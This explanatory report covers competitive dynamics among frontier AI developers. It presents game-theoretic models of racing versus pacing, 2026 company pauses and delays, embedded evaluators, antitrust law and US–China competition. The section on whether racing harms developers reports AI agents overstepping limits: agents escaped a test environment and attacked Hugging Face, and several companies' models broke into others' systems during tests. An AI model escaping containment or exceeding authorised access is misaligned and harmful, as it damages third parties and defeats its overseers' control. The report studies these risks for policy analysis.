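If *r* is 0.10 a year, *α* − *β* is 0.06 and *g* is 0.5, pacing is worth 1/0.07, or about 14.3. Racing is worth 1/(0.04 + *λ*), so it is worth less than pacing once *λ* is above 0.03, which is roughly a 3 per cent chance of disaster a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for what the companies will do. The lower one is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is also 0.03. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever it is at least as profitable for both companies as racing. If one company starts racing, the other races to catch up, so the first gains no lasting advantage.

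The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, determines when racing stops being an equilibrium. It depends on *α* itself, not only on the difference between *α* and *β*. For example, if *α* is 0.08, *β* is 0.02 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.04.

| Yearly hazard | Stable patterns | More profitable for both |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Racing only | Racing |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | Racing and pacing | Pacing |
| Above 0.04 | Pacing only | Pacing |

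The cutoffs differ because a company loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A leader that slows alone from full speed to speed *g* loses growth worth (1 − *g*)*α*. If its rival slows too, the leader gets back (1 − *g*)*β*, because the rival takes less of its business. In the middle range, the hazard is large enough to justify slowing down together but not alone.

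The middle range is a trust dilemma. Two companies racing in this range would both gain if both switched to pacing, but neither can secure that gain alone. If they are level and only one slows down, the hazard stays the same because it depends only on the leading company.

When the hazard is below 0.03 a year, both companies earn more by racing, so racing is not a trap for them. It may still be terrible for everyone else. A hazard of 0.02 a year means an 18 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, and these companies would accept that risk because they would lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also considered the losses to society.

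The middle range widens when companies grow mainly by taking business from each other. If *α* is 0.70 and *β* is 0.64, the difference is still 0.06 and the lower cutoff is still 0.03. But the upper cutoff rises to 0.35, which is about a 30 per cent chance of disaster in a year. Between these cutoffs, the companies could remain stuck in a race that both would like to end. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves them.

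Racing can also continue because it has already gone too far. Suppose the hazard is 0.035 and both companies are above the threshold. If they pause, the systems they have already built remain dangerous until safety work catches up. With the numbers above, both companies would do better to pause if catching up took less than about 1.1 years. If it took longer, both would do better to keep racing, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth while they still faced the hazard. An agreement to pause that would have been worthwhile early on can therefore stop being worthwhile later, even if everyone keeps it.

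### When a rival can hide its progress

In the model described so far, each company can see how capable the other is. In practice, a company may use a new AI system internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a company deploys a capability, its rival cannot see it, and the capability earns no profit and creates no risk.

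A company that races secretly builds a lead during the delay before its rival finds out. The rival can never close that lead and can only respond by racing too. In the middle range of hazards, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay because the danger alone deters a company from racing.

The more business the companies take from each other, the shorter the delay must be for pacing to last. With a hazard of 0.035, *α* at 0.08 and *β* at 0.02, pacing can last with a delay of up to about 9.6 years. With *α* at 0.70 and *β* at 0.64, the limit falls to about 2.6 months, although the payoffs from pacing together and racing together are unchanged. If the delay is longer than the limit, each company gains by secretly abandoning pacing, even though both would rather pace than race. Hiding their progress therefore turns a trust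 dilemma into something much closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that knowing about a rival's capability could make a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a safety level once, so a leader can use the information only to judge how much safety it must sacrifice to stay ahead. In the newer model, a company can respond to what it sees, which gives its rival a reason not to cheat. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help where competitors can still change course. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

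### Three companies racing for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competition makes AI development. The model covers three companies, from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety and the rest to serving customers.

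| | Share spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan assumes that each company's computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months it has grown nearly 2,900-fold. By then, even 0.06 per cent of it is more than the company's entire computing power at the start, so a share that small is not a complete halt.

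Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage less dangerous. A company decides whether another month is worth waiting for by comparing this benefit with what the month would cost it. Gan measures the benefit as the reduction in total hazard, added up over the whole period. A racing company waits only if the reduction is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

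Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.0025. The symbol *κ* measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the total is about 0.083. It has three parts:

- 0.0025 comes from impatience, since later profits are worth less;
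- 0.005 comes from what Gan calls the *hazard externality*, because each company counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds;
- 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

A rule that applied to all three companies would leave only the first part. It would count the whole hazard, and if all three waited a month, nobody's chance of winning would change. The companies would therefore accept a month's delay for one thirty-third of the benefit they demand when racing.

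On these numbers, racing is a trap. Each company expects more than three times as much under the common rule as from racing, once its payoff is multiplied by its chance of surviving to collect it and discounted for delay. But each would do better still by speeding up while the others kept to the rule, so a voluntary pledge would not last. This makes Gan's model a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain pacing without an outside authority. One reason for the difference is that Gan's companies fix their shares for the whole period and cannot punish a rival that speeds up.

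### One company's restraint, and the number of rivals

If one of Gan's three companies cuts its share to 0.06 per cent on its own, the other two slow down a little, from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is only about 27 per cent of the reduction all three would achieve together. It is still a large benefit for one company to provide, but that company gives up much of its chance at the prize.

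The other companies will not necessarily respond this way. Gan finds that when one company slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving company keeps. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The chosen numbers fall exactly on the line between these two cases. One company's example could therefore encourage or weaken restraint, depending on the ratio of the prize to what each survivor keeps, which nobody has measured.

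Adding companies makes the race faster. With two, each spends 11 per cent on capability and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four or five, each spends the maximum of 95 per cent and the chance rises to 81 per cent. These figures are based on the assumption that the total hazard depends on how fast the companies go, not on how many there are. If each additional company brings its own hazard, companies may respond by slowing down, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises. Platt thought that many competitors might find it easier to set up an authority over themselves, but they may also need that authority more.

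Spending more on safety helps less when companies speed up in response. When Gan raises every company's safety share to 25 per cent, the racing companies put all their remaining computing power into capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. It falls to 4 per cent when a common rule also controls speed. Gan therefore expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, will not slow the race.

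Publishing every advance immediately would slow the companies as much as the common rule does. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would make the methods they all shared more dangerous. But this works only if the companies publish everything without delay, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the published work.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and several other inputs to the model from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative, not as estimates. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend 50 per cent on capability, then calculated how strongly the contest must reward speed to make them do so.

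This resembles the circular reasoning that critics found in Skinner. An assumption about how fast companies race determines the size of the reward, which then explains why they race. Gan acknowledges that this assumption largely determines how much the contest contributes to the 0.083. The calculation still shows that if companies would spend half their computing power on capability despite such a danger, impatience and the hazard externality are far too weak to explain it.

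The contest's share of the added risk in Gan's model also depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first, because the two forces multiply each other. The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the gap. Removing it second eliminates only 39 per cent. The average over both orders is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

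If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe would be below about 12 per cent, no reward for speed makes the assumed 50 per cent share an equilibrium. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask about a race this fast, so the right figure for the model may well be higher. But a reader who accepts the survey estimates cannot use these results without choosing a different racing speed.

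### What the models leave out

Researchers chose the payoffs in all these models without measuring what any particular company or government would give up to win, or what it would do if it were sure its rivals would hold back. Some of the risk estimates come from surveys of expert opinion, which don't measure the preferences of the people who make the decisions.

Like most laboratory games, the models also treat each company or state as one person. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party may put short-term gains first because it has to win the next election. A country could therefore race when restraint would serve it better. The reverse is possible too, if voters are more frightened than their government.

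No model combines the race between companies with the race between states. This matters because a remedy for one can make the other worse. If a government limits how fast all its companies can develop AI, they no longer have to fear being overtaken by one another, but a foreign competitor may overtake them all. The government may then refuse to set the limit, even if every company would welcome it. This would be a nested trap of the kind Platt described, and a model with only one level cannot show whether it exists.

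The equations also leave out war, theft and sabotage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the threat of attack is one of the main reasons not to race, but their model includes it only as part of a single payoff. A state that expects an attack on its data centres may decide not to build them, or it may hurry to finish before the attack comes. Theft would shorten a winner's lead and make winning less valuable, but it would also let a state that had promised restraint catch up quickly if it changed its mind.

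In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies know exactly where the safety threshold is, and in the main version they also know how capable their rival is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise. Two companies that sincerely intend to pace might therefore disagree about what is safe. If one believes the threshold is higher than the other does, it will appear to be cheating, and its rival may start racing in response.

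Finally, the case for slowing down depends on safety work continuing in the meantime. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge stopped growing, delay would only expose people to the danger for longer, so racing companies wouldn't choose it and a common rule wouldn't require it. Fudenberg and Koh assume the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the companies do. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument that safety researchers need more capable systems to study and to help with their work, so slowing capabilities would slow safety work too. Suppose pacing cut the speed of the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. With the earlier numbers, the hazard would then have to be above 0.045 a year, instead of 0.03, for pacing together to be more profitable than racing together.

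## Competition and restraint among AI developers

By December 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had said publicly that the industry should slow down, yet the companies were still releasing stronger models every few weeks. The best models had similar scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) ("OpenAI announces Astra and Sol, the first GPT-6.2 models"). OpenAI's previous flagship, released in September, scored about 57, so Anthropic and Google had both overtaken it within about two months. Gemini 4 Neon, which followed soon afterwards, scored 61, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

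The companies also compete on price. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI announced prices 20 per cent below those of the September model. It also claimed a higher score than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. OpenAI chose that comparison, and Fable still ranked first on the independent index.

AI models increasingly help to build their successors. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) ("OpenAI presents its flagship models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol") reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model OpenAI has rated "High" for this ability. If such help becomes important, a company that falls one model behind will also have a weaker assistant for building the next one. Companies could then lose more by leaving the race as the models improve.

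### Rewards and exit costs at each level

In nested social traps, the staff, the company, its investors and the state would each have reasons to continue, and each would add to the others' reasons. The evidence is stronger for some of these levels than for others.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement describes each company and country as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included people who lead AI development, among them Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement is good evidence of what insiders believe, but it does not measure how much they would lose by slowing down.

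The cost of leaving can be easier to see for an employee. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. A researcher who leaves this way gives up money while his colleagues continue the work.

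The clearest company-level evidence comes from Anthropic, which had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company with a long lead can pause for a while and still be ahead, so the new condition suggests that Anthropic was worried about falling behind if it paused alone. It does not show what Anthropic would do if its rivals paused too.

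Google has described similar pressure. In January its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, told Albergotti (2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*) that slower progress "may be a good thing", and that commercial pressure kept companies from sharing research as openly as before. At about the same time, he was talking to Google's chief executive every day about getting products out faster, according to *DeepMind, Google CEOs sync daily to accelerate AI race against OpenAI* (The News International). Most evidence of this kind comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training in September at "a real competitive cost", but gives no figure for lost sales or customers.

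Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 and was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Investors paying such prices probably expect fast growth, but that does not show that they have stopped either company from slowing down. Anthropic announced its longest delay 11 days after the listing.

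Some investors also own parts of several competitors. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI while developing its own AI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in one quarter, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. An investor with shares in two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other, but would still lose if the whole industry grew too slowly to justify its share prices.

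American officials want their companies to stay ahead of China. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Company leaders use the same argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says one of his reasons for not stopping is the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. He may well believe this, but a company that dislikes strict rules also has an interest in stressing what China would gain from them.

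The rivals have been able to cooperate against China. Semafor mentions a partnership between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese developers from replicating their models. The partnership protects the lead all three share, whereas slowing down together would put some of it at risk.

### Whether racing leaves the developers worse off

Rewards for racing and losses from quitting create a trap only if racing also does harm. So far the damage has been modest. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google each later disclosed that their own models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, according to KTVU.

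Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the July attack did little economic damage but fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The case for calling the race a trap rests mainly on forecasts like this one.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, doubts that companies need to coordinate. He thinks they already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* ("The AI giants want to slow down") reports his comparison with cars, in which refusing to sell a faster car until it is safe is very different from giving up on building better ones. This incentive works well for faults that the buyer notices. But the July attack hit a company that was not the buyer, and a customer whose own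 work goes smoothly may never know that a model did harm elsewhere. Such harm is an externality, which customers' choices do little to correct.

Competition also has benefits. OpenAI argues that it drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Delay also harms people if AI would have helped to cure their diseases sooner. Amodei mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Someone who expects large benefits and thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny can reasonably conclude that the race does more good than harm.

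The developers' statements mostly fit a trust dilemma. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and it wants rules that do not put cautious companies at a disadvantage. But a company that planned to race while others held back could make the same statements. How it acted after its rivals had visibly slowed would be better evidence of its intentions.

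### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI stopped part of its work twice. After the July attack it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had resumed training by 17 November, after cutting the models off from the internet, and released GPT-6.2 Astra that day.

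These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks and remain among the leaders. They are weaker evidence of pacing, because OpenAI was responding to its own failures, which it had to fix anyway. Nobody had set a standard for restarting, so OpenAI decided for itself when the models were safe enough.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety work had not gone well enough by then. Anthropic said the delay did not follow any incident. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were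 following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The delay applies to *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up some of the lost time. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help build a successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

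In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much delay these steps would cause. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has been developing its own pacing proposals. The table gives median delays from the project's model.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
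| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Under the same model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use them when training starts. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new AI model. If four models in a row each had to wait 14 days, the waits would total 56 days, but the company would lose less time than that because its researchers could keep using the older model. All these figures are very uncertain because AI research has not yet been fully automated.

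The delay may matter more as a signal. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment, rivals responded to a complete halt but ignored a partial one. Anthropic's delay looks more like a partial halt, because it affects one stage of one model and came only three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

### Who can check, and what a breach would cost

Amodei's September essay also proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Anthropic immediately committed to this and has since started working with evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, and by December OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of them, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz,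 2026).

OpenAI says it cannot find out whether its rivals are as careful as they claim. Evaluators could tell it, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model they would also make it harder to race in secret. But this works only if the company being evaluated cannot dismiss them for a bad report, and if they may share their findings with outsiders, who would not be reassured by reports that went only to the company's own managers.

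The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and not legally binding. Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

Existing laws carry penalties, but they do not limit how fast companies develop AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies and to order a model off the European market. A company might still use a new model inside its American laboratories without selling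 it in Europe, and this internal use could allow AI to speed up its own development.

China and the United States have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold what the US government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The channel could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but neither government has agreed to slow AI development.

| Measure | Whom it binds | How outsiders could see a breach | What a breach costs |
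|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI, by its own choice | Mostly from OpenAI's own statements | Loss of trust |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own choice | Anthropic's statements, perhaps its evaluators | Loss of trust |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Reports by the evaluators, if they may publish | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
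| California and New York laws | Large developers | Company reports, incidents, whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers that sell in the EU | Documents, tests by the Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from sale |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Incident reports | None |

None of these measures creates a superordinate regulator with power over the speed of development. Amodei now wants one, established by a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how far AI may build its own successors and pace the most capable models. The government could block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release. Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, describes an earlier proposal from Hassabis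 for a standards body within the US government, modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the proposal included no plan for what to do if the body found a model dangerous.

### Whether rivals slowed in response

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. A few days later, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an argument that a training run is safe enough, before any run it expected to make a model much more capable. He also said that pacing would be "well worth this cost", according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

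Google's releases did not slow down. Neon was its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced one introduced on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. But releases are a poor measure of the speed of research. A model that comes out in November may have finished its main training months earlier, and a company could slow its training while still selling what it has already built.

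OpenAI responded within hours of Anthropic announcing its delay, with a proposal instead of a matching delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise them as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold.

OpenAI would measure progress partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, while a probability of one half would give 2. OpenAI has published its own figures over time, a real concession because they are commercially sensitive and give competitors some idea of how fast the company is advancing.

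The measure has serious limitations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") adds that the proposal includes no verifier for the limits and no penalty for exceeding them. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a shared measure but thinks only a law can make every company comply.

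Amodei also believes that competition can spread good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When a new recruit says he chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks him to tell the companies he turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff is a counter-reinforcement that works without a regulator. The evidence is again Anthropic's own account. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators is a better example because outsiders can see it, although OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and had its own reasons to accept the evaluators.

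Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to keep up with the leaders to influence them, and so speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei concedes this tension, and also that the strategy still works, though less well, for a company that is not in front. The second concession weakens the case for staying in the lead. Whether the strategy does more good than harm depends on how much other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices and how much Anthropic speeds them up, and nobody has measured either.

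### Agreements on pace and antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This usually helps the public. Sellers would earn more if none of them cut prices, so a price war is a collective-bad dilemma for them, but the law stops them from agreeing to end it, and their customers benefit from the lower prices. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like an agreement to produce less, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

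On 18 September, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the heads of these companies made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*). To win, they will have to show that there was an agreement, since companies can make similar announcements on the same day without one.

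Lawyers disagree on whether safety would justify an agreement among AI developers. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would also rely on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to accept a restriction if a legitimate joint project needs it. But in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work. A court could likewise reject a defence by AI companies that competition itself is unsafe.

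John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed joint work on safety procedures and presented later releases as a consequence of it. A shared safety standard can also break the law if the companies agree to treat it as a maximum. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

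Antitrust law leaves more room for sharing information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could usually exchange technical details of cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research and standard-setting, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight.

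*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Amodei had suggested a narrow one for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies were already discussing safety and didn't need a waiver to do so. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

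Antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone, which may lose it customers, but exposes it to a lawsuit if it agrees with its rivals to slow down together. This makes a voluntary agreement harder, but a legislature could still impose the same limit on everyone. Antitrust law also does not explain why no company has held back on its own for long enough to lose its place.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

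Many critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

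Regulatory capture is a danger in AI, as in any regulated industry, but a rule's effect depends on whom it restrains. Suppose three companies have models that score 60 and a newcomer has one that scores 45. A rule that caps scores at 62 this year would let the newcomer gain 17 points but the leaders only 2, so the leaders would lose most of their advantage. If the rule instead required every developer to spend $50 million on tests, the leaders could easily afford it, but the newcomer might have to give up.

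Amodei also proposes things that a company looking for protection probably wouldn't want. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits over the harm it causes. But the requirements for testing and evaluators could be expensive, and critics would have a stronger case if the final law applied them to small developers whose models are far from the frontier.

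### Whether the United States can slow down alone

Even a fair American law would not bind China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued in December 2026 that the United States could still slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, but part of China's progress comes from following American companies. Chinese companies train models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. They also buy training data a few months later, when it is cheaper, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work.

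The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but Chinese companies make up about half of this lead through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies slowed down and produced fewer new models to copy, Chinese companies would slow down as well.

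A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the United States starts seven months ahead and cuts its speed by half.

| | China's speed | How long the US lead lasts | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| China does not depend on American progress | Unchanged | 14 months | 7 months |
| Half of China's speed depends on American progress | Falls by a quarter | 28 months | 14 months |

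The extra time is how much later the United States reaches a given level of capability than it would have at full speed. In the first row, American companies make seven months of progress in 14 months, so they gain seven months for safety work before China catches up. The dependence in the second row doubles the time gained. The real figure could be higher, since there is less to copy as the gap closes, or lower, if the United States wants to keep some of its lead.

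ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would only make companies wait longer before releasing finished models. This is not pacing, because it would not slow research. But a six-month delay would deprive Chinese companies of about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or even grow.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its defences have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences held, China's speed would depend less on America's, so each month that America slowed down would use up more of its lead. But the lead would also grow, perhaps towards 13 months. Amodei hopes tighter export controls on advanced chips will lengthen it further.

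Lifland disagrees mainly about how much time safety requires. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible American lead. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The United States might manage a one-year slowdown alone on the more favourable assumptions above, but a ten-year slowdown would require a deal with China.

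The two sides disagree less about what to do first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This plan resembles the time-limited concessions that Plous recommended to the superpowers. The pause would give up some of the American lead to find out whether China's government is racing out of fear or to win.

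### Whether to ban development outright

Some people think slowing down is not enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI.

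Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, but they see no need to stop at the present level.

Much of this dispute comes from disagreement about the size of the risk. Soares observes that some experts put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5 per cent and others at 50 per cent or more. Suppose that two years of careful development would halve either figure. Someone who started at 5 per cent might think the benefits worth the remaining 2.5 per cent risk, but almost nobody would accept a 25 per cent risk for a faster cure for cancer.

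A ban on superintelligence would also require most of the measures that pacing requires. Governments would have to decide which systems count as superintelligent, measure how close a model was to that threshold, and find secret projects in other countries. A total ban on large training runs would be easier to police than a limit on the pace of development, because inspectors would only have to detect runs, not judge how capable the resulting models were. But every company and government would have to give up more, so each would be more tempted to cheat.
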